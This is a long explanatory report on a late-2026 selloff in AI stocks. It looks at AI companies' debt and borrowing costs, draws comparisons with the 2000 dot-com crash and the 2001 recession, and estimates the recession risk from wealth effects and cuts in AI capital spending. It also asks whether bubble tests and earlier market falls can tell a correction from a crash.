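| Hyperscalers | Profits from established businesses | 6.58% on the bonds for Meta's Hyperion in 2025 |
| SpaceX | Several businesses, including AI | 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale in 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Contracts to rent out computing power | Up to 15% |
| Oracle | Software profits and AI computing contracts | Shares about 65% below their 2025 high on 18 November |
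| Independent AI developers | Future profits and new investment | OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027 |

Meta's rate, the first in the table, dates from when government bonds paid less, so Meta would probably have had to offer more in November 2026. That would narrow the gap with CoreWeave's rate somewhat, but not close it.

An interest rate of 15% makes it hard to profit from chips that lose their value quickly. If a neocloud borrows the full price of chips that last five years, its first-year costs are 20% of the price for depreciation and 15% for interest. It has to earn 35% of the price that year to cover both, before paying for electricity or staff. At Hyperion's rate, the total would be less than 27%.

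The price of CoreWeave's credit default swaps, which pay out if the company defaults, rose sharply in October. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that its backlog of contracts was more than enough to support its debts. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, though Nvidia, as a shareholder, has an interest in that being true. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that investors had singled out CoreWeave's unsecured debt. Lenders with a claim on chips or contracts may have been charging less, so Huang and the swap traders could both have been right.

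Oracle's backlog of AI computing orders, like CoreWeave's, is worth less if AI developers can't pay. Perkins listed Oracle among the companies most vulnerable to an AI crash, together with neoclouds, independent developers and suppliers to builders. Unlike CoreWeave, however, Oracle has an established software business.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) hold the riskier parts of data center debt, according to the Federal Reserve. Investors were already taking money out of business development companies in the autumn of 2026, and some of these funds were limiting withdrawals. A fund that has to return money to investors can't make many new loans, so funding could dry up even if AI companies keep to their plans.

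The economist Torsten Slok (2026) was more optimistic. In a paper for an ECB forum, he argued that pension funds, insurers and government investment funds were providing much more of the money than in earlier cycles. These investors can wait many years for repayment, and he thought a pension fund was a better lender for a data center with a 20-year life than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight.

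His argument applies better to buildings than to chips, which may be obsolete long before 20 years have passed. The ECB paper raises concerns about loans that outlast the equipment they paid for. Patient investors also make only existing debts more stable. They can hold a 20-year bond through a crash and still refuse to buy the next one, and the build-out needs new money every year.

### How far the likeness to 2000 goes

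Jim Cramer, who presents the CNBC program *Mad Money*, rejected the comparison with the dot-com crash on 5 November. He argued that investors had bid up hundreds of worthless companies in 2000, while only a few chipmakers and neoclouds had got out of control in 2026. He called the companies whose shares were falling "mostly lucrative companies with stocks that went too high" (Lange, 2026, *Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000"*). He also argued that data centers make a valuable product, and that computing power could become even more valuable if political opposition prevented new centers from opening.

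Cramer conceded that debt was a real danger. CoreWeave and Nebius had borrowed billions, and he warned that "not all of these companies are going to make it."

Lange added that the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, was 16.61 on 4 November, far below the 30 that signals great fear. But the market plunged the next day, so that reading can't show that investors stayed calm.

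Cramer was right that AI's leading suppliers were profitable, but so was Cisco in 2000. Cisco's profits vanished because its customers lost their funding. His argument about scarce computing power has a similar flaw, because fewer new data centers would help the owners of existing ones charge more, but chipmakers and builders earn their money from new construction.

Three features of the AI boom resemble 2000. Many AI developers and their largest customers lose money, suppliers help to fund purchases of their own products, and interest rates are rising. Rising rates are probably the least important of the three for hyperscalers. Perkins forecast that they would sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027. An extra percentage point of interest would cost them $4 billion a year, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of billions. But further increases could end the expansion of a company that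 already pays 15% interest.

Hyperscalers can stop building and survive, which is the biggest difference from the dot-com era. Pets.com and the telecom start-ups had no profitable older business to fall back on. If a cloud company with $150 billion in operating cash flow cuts its capital spending from $180 billion to $120 billion, its free cash flow rises from minus $30 billion to $30 billion. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, told Reuters that slower spending would make the cycle last longer.

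But the same cut takes $60 billion of sales away from chipmakers and builders. A hyperscaler's strength protects its lenders much better than it protects its suppliers. A hyperscaler can also cut only so much, because it has to pay for the leases and purchases it has already agreed to.

Computing power was still scarce in November, which also supports the optimists' case. GPU rental prices remained strong in the week of the selloff's worst losses, and in October Greenhaus had cited the earnings of Taiwan Semiconductor, which makes chips for AI companies, as evidence of healthy demand. Scarcity gives hyperscalers a good reason to keep building, but it is weaker evidence that neoclouds and developers can do the same, because they need lenders as well as customers.

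In Perkins's view, even slower growth in spending would cause trouble, because developers have promised data center owners rising payments and the owners have borrowed against those promises. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion for computing this year and $40 billion next year, while its revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. It needs $10 billion from investors this year and $20 billion next year. If investors provide $10 billion again, it can't pay, even though its revenue has doubled.

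Perkins forecast that AI companies would issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including the hyperscalers' $400 billion. The Federal Reserve had already counted more than $680 billion of debt in the first ten months of 2026. If the two figures cover the same kinds of debt, which is uncertain, monthly borrowing would fall from about $68 billion in 2026 to $58 billion in 2027.

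## Could falling AI stocks cause a recession?

Falling AI stocks could cause a recession, but by early December 2026 the AI selloff was probably too small to cause one just by making shareholders poorer. A cut in AI capital spending would do more damage, because that spending equaled about 3% of US output. The recession after the dot-com boom also came mainly from a fall in business investment.

### The recession of 2001

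The recession that Mackintosh blamed for the second selloff lasted from March to November 2001, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003). The NBER is the private organization that dates American recessions. At eight months, the recession was slightly shorter than the average for recessions since the Second World War.

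It was also shallow. Output, the value of everything the economy produces, fell by only 0.6%, and Nordhaus (2002), in *The Mildest Recession*, placed it in the least severe of five categories. Labonte and Makinen (2003), in *The 2001 Economic Recession*, a report for the US Congress, give these growth rates:

| 2001, annual rates | Output | Consumer spending | Investment, excluding inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
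| First quarter | −0.6% | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Second quarter | −1.6% | +1.4% | −11.1% |
| Third quarter | −0.3% | +1.5% | −4.3% |

In the 2001 recession, consumers kept increasing their spending while companies cut theirs. Equipment investment normally accounts for 10% to 20% of the fall in output during a recession, but in 2001 it accounted for 120%, according to *Investment, Overhang, and Tax Policy* (Goolsbee and Desai, 2004). The figure exceeded 100% because the rest of the economy grew. For example, if output falls by $100 billion and equipment investment falls by $120 billion, everything else has grown by $20 billion.

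The 2001 recession can't explain all of the Nasdaq's fall. The index was already 68% below its peak by 4 April 2001, only weeks after the recession began, and it fell 46% between January and October 2002, after the recession had ended.

The NBER didn't announce the start of the 2001 recession until 26 November of that year, the month the recession ended (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001*, 2001). The lack of a declared recession in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the economy was safe.

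### Did the dot-com crash cause it?

Economists agree that falling investment drove the 2001 recession, but they are less sure that falling share prices drove the fall in investment. Spending on equipment and software dropped 8.8% during 2001 and took 0.8 percentage points off economic growth, according to McCarthy's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (2004). Communications equipment accounted for the largest part of the drop.

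McCarthy found that telephone companies had badly misjudged their prospects. They normally invested the equivalent of 15% to 20% of their existing equipment each year, but in 2000 they invested almost 33%. Justifying that would have required their profits to grow by about 9% to 10% a year after inflation, compared with 3.5% before the boom.

His earlier article, *Equipment expenditures since 1995* (2001), found that companies would have invested about as much in the late 1990s even if share prices had stayed near their historical average. This suggests that share prices and investment rose together because investors and managers had the same hopes, and fell together when those hopes faded.

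But a study of total investment can miss companies that depended on the stock market for cash. McCarthy accepted that falling share prices probably made it harder for some industries to pay for equipment, which fits what happened to the start-ups that bought from Cisco. *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* (2003), by the congressional Joint Economic Committee, puts more blame on the bubble, arguing that companies took years to clear away the bad investments they made during it.

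Other factors besides the crash contributed to the 2001 recession. The Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, an increase that Labonte and Makinen thought might have been excessive. The price of oil rose from $10 a barrel in February 1999 to more than $30 for several months in 2000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably mattered less, because output was already shrinking before them and began to grow again in the next quarter.

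### When shareholders spend less

Falling share prices can affect the wider economy in two ways, according to Kommersant's summary of Mackintosh's column. They can reduce investment in AI infrastructure, which would hurt equipment makers, energy suppliers and their lenders. They can also make private investors poorer, who then spend less.

The effect on shareholders' spending is hard to measure because share prices also fall when investors expect a weaker economy. A crash can therefore come before a drop in spending without causing it. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing American counties. When the market rises, counties whose residents own more shares gain more. In those counties, employment and pay rose at businesses that serve local customers, but employment didn't rise at businesses that sell to the whole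 country. One would expect this pattern if shareholders were spending their gains near home.

From these differences, they estimated that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by about 3.2 cents a year, two years after the change. An earlier draft put the figure at 2.8 cents, according to NBER's *New Estimates of the Stock Market Wealth Effect*. Estimates from other studies they review range from almost nothing to 15 cents, but several recent ones are close to 3 cents.

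Companies on the Nasdaq lost about $4 trillion in market value in the week to 20 November, according to Khaberni's *ناسداك يهوي ويخسر نحو 4 تريليونات دولار من قيمته خلال أسبوع* (2026), a Jordanian news report. The figure is plausible. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% that week, which implies that its companies had been worth about $40 trillion. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports a $2.5 trillion loss from the 5.5% fall on 5 November, which implies a similar total value of about $45 trillion.

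If Americans owned all the shares and cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, a $4 trillion loss would lower spending by $128 billion a year. The table below assumes that foreigners own a fifth of the shares and that US output is about $32 trillion a year. The other losses in the table are the $4 trillion scaled by the movement of the Nasdaq Composite.

| Period | Loss in value | Americans' share | Lower spending per year | Share of US output |
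|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 20 November | $4.0 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $102 billion | 0.3% |
| 13 November to 4 December | $1.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $39 billion | 0.1% |
| 6 October to 20 November | $7.9 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $203 billion | 0.6% |
| 6 October to 4 December | $5.4 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $139 billion | 0.4% |

The rebound after 20 November recovered more than three-fifths of that week's loss. But that week was only part of the selloff, so the last row best shows where shareholders stood in early December. A reduction of 0.4% would slow the economy but would not normally shrink it. These figures leave out shares listed elsewhere, such as Oracle's. They would almost double if calculated using 6 cents on the dollar, which is near the top of the estimates from national data.

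The true effect could also be smaller, because it takes up to two years to build and prices may recover before then. Many shareholders had probably not yet raised their spending to match their large gains from earlier in 2026, so the selloff mostly kept them from spending more later rather than forcing them to cut back.

However, the same percentage fall in share prices matters more now than in 2001, because the stock market is much larger relative to the economy. *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (IMF, January 2026) puts the value of US shares at 226% of yearly output, up from 132% in 2001. A 10% fall in US share prices would erase wealth equal to about 23% of a year's output in 2026, compared with 13% in 2001. At a rate of 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 0.7% of output instead of 0.4%, before allowing for foreign owners.

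### When AI companies build less

Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. A company whose share price halves has to sell twice as many new shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also charge more because they see a low share price as a sign of risk. According to Ya Libnan, on 5 November investors already feared a reckoning for smaller companies that higher interest rates had left short of funding.

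Hyperscalers could keep building, but they might build less if they came to share investors' doubts about AI's returns. The smaller borrowers could be forced to cut back.

Perkins estimated that American technology companies were spending about $1 trillion a year on AI. That is about 3% of US output, but some of the money paid for data centers abroad, so the share spent in the United States was lower. In January, the IMF noted that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001, according to the South Korean news site fnnews (2026).

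If companies cut spending on data centers, American output would fall by less than the cut because some of the equipment is imported. For example, if a company cancels a $100 million data center that would have used $40 million of imported equipment, American output falls by $60 million and foreign suppliers lose the other $40 million.

Economic growth can slow even if AI spending only stops rising. If spending rises from $700 billion one year to $1 trillion the next, the extra $300 billion adds almost 1% to output, before subtracting imports. If spending stays at $1 trillion the year after, it adds nothing to growth, even though builders and chipmakers are as busy as before.

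In the investment bust of 2001, business spending on all kinds of equipment and software fell from 9.7% of output in 2000 to 8.1% in 2002, by McCarthy's figures. That drop of 1.6 percentage points, together with higher interest rates and oil prices, produced a mild recession. If AI spending equal to 3% of output disappeared, the loss would be nearly twice as large, before subtracting spending on imports.

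### TS Lombard's scenario for 2028

In his October report, Perkins also worked out what a full AI bust might do. He thought the boom would most likely end in early 2028. Wallstreetcn's summary gives these estimates:

| Effect | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Down 30% | Technology's share of the market returns to its level before ChatGPT |
| Technology shares | Down 40% | As above |
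| Other shares | Down about 20% | As above |
| Stock market wealth | Down about $20 trillion | The falls above |
| US output | About 2 percentage points lower | The rise in technology investment since 2023 reverses completely |
| Jobs | 800,000 lost | All jobs from the AI construction boom disappear |
| Credit losses | $125 billion to $190 billion | 35% of the debt at risk defaults |

Perkins based his estimate for output on technology companies' capital spending, which he expected to rise by about three percentage points as a share of output between 2023 and early 2028. He assumed that all of this rise would reverse and that lower imports would absorb part of the loss. According to Wallstreetcn, the IMF had reached almost the same estimate of the effect on US output.

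The credit losses follow from four assumptions. AI companies and projects would owe about $2.9 trillion, and a quarter of that, or $725 billion, would be at risk. If 35% of the debt at risk defaulted between 2028 and 2030, defaults would total about $254 billion. Lenders would recover between a quarter and a half of the defaulted debt and lose the remaining $127 billion to $190 billion.

These losses would be small compared with the $20 trillion that shareholders would lose, so Perkins didn't expect another 2008. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, had also argued that an AI bust was unlikely to become a systemic crisis, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*.

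Perkins expected only a mild recession, like those of 1990 and 2001. He argued that households and companies outside AI had not borrowed too much, and that the Federal Reserve would have plenty of room to cut interest rates. Lower rates would help poorer households, home buyers and people who had put off large purchases, all of whom had suffered from high rates during the AI boom.

This argument may be weakest on shareholders' spending. If shareholders cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for every dollar they lose, and foreigners own a fifth of the shares, a $20 trillion loss would lower domestic spending by about $510 billion a year, or roughly 1.5% of output. If Perkins's two percentage points don't include this effect, the recession could be considerably worse than he expected unless rate cuts offset it.

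Perkins calculated that losing 800,000 jobs would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, before any wider loss of business confidence. In the mild recession of 2001, unemployment rose much more, from 3.9% in September 2000 to 5.6% in November 2001.

Perkins worried most that a crash might push companies to use AI to cut costs, so that hiring stayed weak even after output recovered. Similarly, in the 20 months after the 2001 recession ended, employers cut almost a million more jobs because rising productivity let them produce more with fewer workers.

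A bust in late 2026 would follow a smaller boom than the one in Perkins's scenario. He estimated that the actual boom had created about 500,000 jobs so far, and much of the debt in his scenario did not yet exist.

### Interest rates in 2001 and 2026

The Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates when the 2001 recession began. At the end of 2026 it was raising them.

| | 2001 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
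| Federal Reserve's main rate | Cut from 6.5% to 1.75% between 3 January and 11 December | Raised to 3.75%–4% on 16 September |
| Next move | – | Rise to 4%–4.25% expected on 9 December |
| Inflation | 3.4% in the year to December 2000 | 3.8% in October |
| Unemployment | 4.2% in the first quarter | 4% in November |

The September rate increase was the first in three years (Hürriyet Daily News' *Fed expected to raise rates as inflation bites*). In October, two officials raised the possibility of a half-point increase (ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026)). Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consulting firm RSM, expected the December increase because demand was "torrid" (RSM's *Market Minute* (2026)). Another increase looked likely in early 2027, according to a poll of economists in International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026).

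The table's inflation figure for 2026 uses the Federal Reserve's preferred price index, which usually gives a lower result than the consumer price index used for 2000. The real gap in inflation between the two years was therefore probably wider than the table shows. Inflation had exceeded the Federal Reserve's 2% target for almost six years, and the war with Iran had recently pushed up energy prices.

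Hiring was much weaker than demand. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). The unemployment rate still fell to 4%, partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker estimated that, with immigration near zero, average growth of 47,000 jobs a month over the last three months was enough to keep unemployment from rising, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

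The November jobs report is weak evidence about the selloff because the official survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the market's worst week began on 16 November. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

If AI companies cut their spending sharply, inflation would probably ease, because the build-out was adding to it. The Federal Reserve could then reverse course, as Perkins assumed. That would be harder if expensive energy kept inflation high while the rest of the economy weakened.

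The Federal Reserve would also have less room to cut interest rates than in 2001, when it lowered its main rate by 4.75 percentage points. The same cut from its early December 2026 level would take the rate below zero. Even the 2001 cuts gave limited help to companies borrowing long-term. The average yield on the safest corporate bonds fell only from 7.5% to 6.9% between the last quarter of 2000 and the last quarter of 2001. Labonte and Makinen also pointed out that companies with more computers and software than they needed had little reason to buy more, however low rates went.

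## Can an earlier crash show what comes next?

Investors in November 2026 could learn from an earlier crash how an AI bust might unfold, but not whether one had begun. Most stock market falls as large as that month's do not become bear markets. The odds were worse for chip shares, because industries whose shares have risen as fast as theirs have crashed about half the time.

### How often falls deepen

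The S&P 500 has fallen at least 6% from a record high 56 times since 1928, and 16 of those falls (29%) exceeded 15%, according to Kadoa. Veiga gives similar figures from the research firm CFRA, which counts 39 falls of at least 10% since 1946. Of those, 25 ended as corrections and 14 (36%) became bear markets.

The 25 corrections took an average of 130 days to reach their low, with an average loss of 14.1%, and another 112 days to recover. The index fell 32% in the average bear market. On 20 November 2026, the AI selloff was 45 days old and the S&P 500 was down 11.6%. The selloff could have continued until February, and the index could have fallen a little further, without exceeding an average correction.

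These frequencies are a better starting point than a single precedent because anyone who chooses a precedent already knows how it ended. Comparing 2026 with 2000 suggests a long crash, while comparing it with April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 19% and returned to its record within four months, suggests a quick recovery.

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) argued that people remember the few booms that ended in crashes and forget the rest. One of his examples is the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa whose shares doubled in 1602. An investor who took this for a bubble and sold in 1603 would have waited 80 years for the price to fall back to its level before the rise.

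Frequencies have limits too. Thirty-nine falls is a small sample, and most of them did not follow a boom like the one in AI.

### What usually follows a boom

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares crashed within the next two years, meaning they fell at least 40% from a high.

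Crashes were more common after larger rises:

| Minimum two-year rise, in total and relative to the market | Cases | Share that crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Over all two-year periods, an industry had a 14% chance of crashing.

Even so, selling as soon as an industry had doubled brought no clear benefit. On average, the 40 industries gained 7% over the next year and had lost that gain by the end of the second. Those that crashed rose another 30% over about six months before they fell.

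Chipmakers met the study's criteria in December 2025, according to Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Meet Harvard's Criteria for a Bubble* (2025) reported that 29 individual S&P 500 companies also met the criteria, including 18 in AI. The technology sector as a whole did not meet them. Its largest two-year lead over the S&P 500 was 69 percentage points, according to *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* in Barron's.

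The chip index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its record on 22 June 2026. That peak came about six months after the warning, as in the average crash in the study, though chipmakers may have met the criteria before December 2025. On 4 December 2026 the index was 36% below its record, close to the study's threshold for a crash. But it was still about 32% above its level at the end of 2025, so investors who sold on the warning would have done better to hold.

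The study also found features that set apart the booms that crashed. In those booms, volatility had usually increased, more companies had issued shares, newer companies had risen most, and prices had accelerated. The chip index's 88% gain in one quarter fits the pattern of accelerating prices. Sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that didn't, so Nvidia's record revenue is less reassuring than it seems.

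The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks because it partly reflects the 1929 and dot-com crashes. Nine of the 21 crashes followed booms that met the criteria in 1928–29 or 1999–2000. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar rate abroad, where 53 of 107 booms crashed, but many of those booms also overlapped with one another.

Whole markets crash much less often than single industries. Goetzmann studied stock markets around the world and found 72 cases since 1900 in which a market doubled in one year. Three of those markets lost at least half their value the next year, and six doubled again. After five years, 15% were at less than half their boom-year level and 27% had doubled again.

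The two studies differ partly because they define a crash differently. Suppose shares double to $100, rise to $130 and then fall 40% to $78. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash because they measure from the high. Goetzmann doesn't, because the shares have lost only 22% since they doubled.

The S&P 500 had risen about 80% in the three years before its October 2026 record. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts 158 months in which American shares had risen at least 75% over three years. Of these, 29 were followed by a complete reversal within five years and 30 by another gain of at least 75%. Many of these months belong to the same few booms, and the researchers warned against calculating precise odds from so few events.

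### Statistical tests for a bubble

Some economists test for bubbles by estimating a coefficient that measures how strongly each day's price depends on the previous day's. If the coefficient is 1, the price moves at random. If it is above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and economists call the price explosive. With a coefficient of 1.01 and no other influences, a price would double in about 70 trading days.

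Three recent studies applied such tests to AI shares and reached different results:

| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubbles in the Nasdaq and six of the Magnificent 7 |
| Sarkar and Wells | 2022 to early 2026 | Continuing bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, but none in the Nasdaq |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | No explosive growth in the Nasdaq beyond what technology explains |

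Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, found the most bubbles, including in every Magnificent 7 stock except Apple.

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) argued that the usual tests mistake large price swings for bubbles. One of these tests found bubbles in nearly all of the 12 large technology companies they tested, whichever period they chose. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, found fewer.

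*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. A new technology can make profits grow faster for a while, and share prices may then rise explosively without speculation. In simulated markets with no bubble, the standard test detected one at least 93% of the time.

To correct for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq normally moves with productivity, patents and investment in information technology, then tested only the remaining movement for explosive growth. In the dot-com boom, they found it only from December 1999 to March 2000, and that result was weak and disappeared with some other choices of data. From 2020 to 2025, the Nasdaq averaged about 17% below the level implied by the technology measures.

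This adjustment may hide an AI bubble, because excess investment in data centers would raise the estimate of what shares should be worth. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a boom can inflate their technology measures, so they didn't treat their result as proof that there was no speculation.

None of the three studies covers the record highs of June and October 2026. Even with newer data, the tests would probably be too slow to give an answer in November. Sarkar and Wells date the end of the dot-com bubble to September 2000, six months after the Nasdaq's peak. A similar delay after the October 2026 record would last until April 2027.

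In these tests, a bubble can also end without a crash. According to the tests, a bubble in Nvidia ended in September 2024, but the shares were rising again that autumn and set a record in October 2026.

Wang and Chen (2026) concluded in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that no single test can establish whether there is a bubble. A share may look too expensive because investors are wrong or because the economist has misestimated its value. In May 2026 they thought bubbles were most likely in private AI developers, speculative data centers and AI applications with thin profits. They saw more support for the prices of the largest listed suppliers, whose shares led the selloff six months later.

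### Falls that recovered

The Nasdaq's falls before 2000 had several causes, and each alarmed investors. In February 1997 the network equipment maker 3Com warned of weak profits and lost about 27% in one day, according to Huxiu. That October, a financial crisis spread from Southeast Asia to Hong Kong and then to American shares. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, nearly collapsed.

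In 1998, the Nasdaq fell 26% in about three months. Fourteen banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. Internet companies could still raise money and kept buying equipment, so the industry kept growing.

Later falls were just as large, and the Nasdaq recovered from those too:

| Fall in the Nasdaq | Loss | What followed |
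|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 26% | New records |
| 10 March to 14 April 2000 | 34% | A total loss of 78%, and 15 years to recover |
| Covid, 2020 | 30% | Back at its record 3.5 months after the old high |
| 2022 | 36% | Back after 2.3 years |
| April 2025 | 24% | Back after 6.5 months |
| 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 18% | Unknown |

Investors could not have told from the size of the early losses which fall was the dangerous one. The Nasdaq lost nearly as much in the Covid fall as in the first five weeks of the dot-com crash, and slightly more in 2022. The 2026 loss of 18% was smaller than any of the others, which is mildly encouraging, but every larger fall in the table also reached 18% before it deepened.

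The rebound by early December 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because much larger rallies failed during the dot-com crash.

A precedent that fits one fall in share prices well may not fit the next. In August 2026, Huxiu's commentary compared that summer's fall in AI shares to a mixture of the falls of 1996, 1997 and 1998. Investors were worried about a peak in chip profits, the quality of earnings and the wider economy, but funding was still available. The Nasdaq-100 recovered by October, as the comparison suggested it would, and then fell again.

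### What analysts predicted

Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the selloff, often by looking to different earlier crashes. Dan Ives compared it to those of March 2020 and April 2025, after which prices recovered within months. He told clients that selling was a mistake and that the panic was a chance to buy shares in AI's eventual winners, Croucher reported. But a pandemic and a trade war caused those crashes. In 2026 many investors doubted the technology industry's own returns, and such doubts may last longer.

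Michael Burry had drawn the parallel with 2000 a year earlier, when he compared Nvidia with Cisco. David Trainer also expected a long bust because he thought companies had invested far too much in AI. Neither man said when stocks would hit bottom, so a few weeks of rising prices could not prove them wrong.

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, also left the timing open. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defined a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Drawing on a study of more than 300 such bubbles, he expected the American market to fall back to its trend "sooner or later". He may be right, but his forecast doesn't show whether the fall began in October 2026.

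Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the financial company Nationwide, told clients that heavy selling might improve the odds of a lasting rally into the end of the year. The rebound by 4 December was consistent with his view, though he had presented it only as a possibility.

### Signs that would separate a correction from a crash

A useful sign is one that is common in crashes and rare in corrections. Suppose a correction has a 36% chance of becoming a bear market, as the figures since 1946 suggest. If analysts are still raising their earnings forecasts six weeks after the peak in 80% of future bear markets and 90% of other corrections, seeing them do so lowers the chance only to 33%. If large customers cut their spending in 50% of bear markets but only 5% of other corrections, seeing such cuts raises it to 85%. (These percentages are invented, apart from the 36%.)

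The commentary on Huxiu lists the signs that would show falling prices were damaging the AI industry itself. By early December 2026, the latest readings were mostly reassuring:

| Sign of a crash | Latest reading |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers cut their spending plans | They had not done so by 18 November |
| Customers cancel chip orders | On 17 November Nvidia still forecast higher revenue for the next quarter |
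| Rental prices for AI chips fall | Prices were still strong in the week of 16 November |
| Lenders demand wider credit spreads | Spreads had widened for hyperscalers by late October but had barely changed for investment-grade companies overall |
| Analysts lower their earnings forecasts | Forecasts for the S&P 500 were about $421 a share on 20 November, against about $415 on 5 November |
| AI developers' revenue stalls | OpenAI's was roughly flat over the two months to the end of November |

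The two earnings forecasts are the index's price divided by its price-earnings ratio. They come from different sources, so the small rise means little, but they show no sharp fall during the worst of the selling.

High forecasts are weak reassurance. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied individual shares that soared and then crashed, and found that the risk of a crash was highest when forecasts were most optimistic, according to Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025). Klement reported in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* that about a quarter of these shares took more than a year from their peak to lose half their value.

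Credit spreads and chip rental prices can change within days, while cancelled orders can take months to affect sales, as they did at Cisco. Nvidia's delayed quarterly report, expected by 9 December, should give an earlier view of any cancellations through its figures for inventories and unpaid customer bills. The late-October reading for credit spreads most needs updating because it came before the worst of the selling.

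Evidence from spending plans would take even longer to arrive. Huxiu's test is met only if several cloud companies cut their AI spending for at least two quarters in a row and blame weak AI revenue or low use of their equipment. If they reported the first cuts in the results due in January 2027, the second would not come until about April.

The stall in OpenAI's revenue was the clearest bad sign by 4 December, but it covered only two months at one company, whose customers may have moved to competitors. If other developers' revenue also stalled and chip rental prices began to fall, weak demand for AI would be a much more likely explanation.
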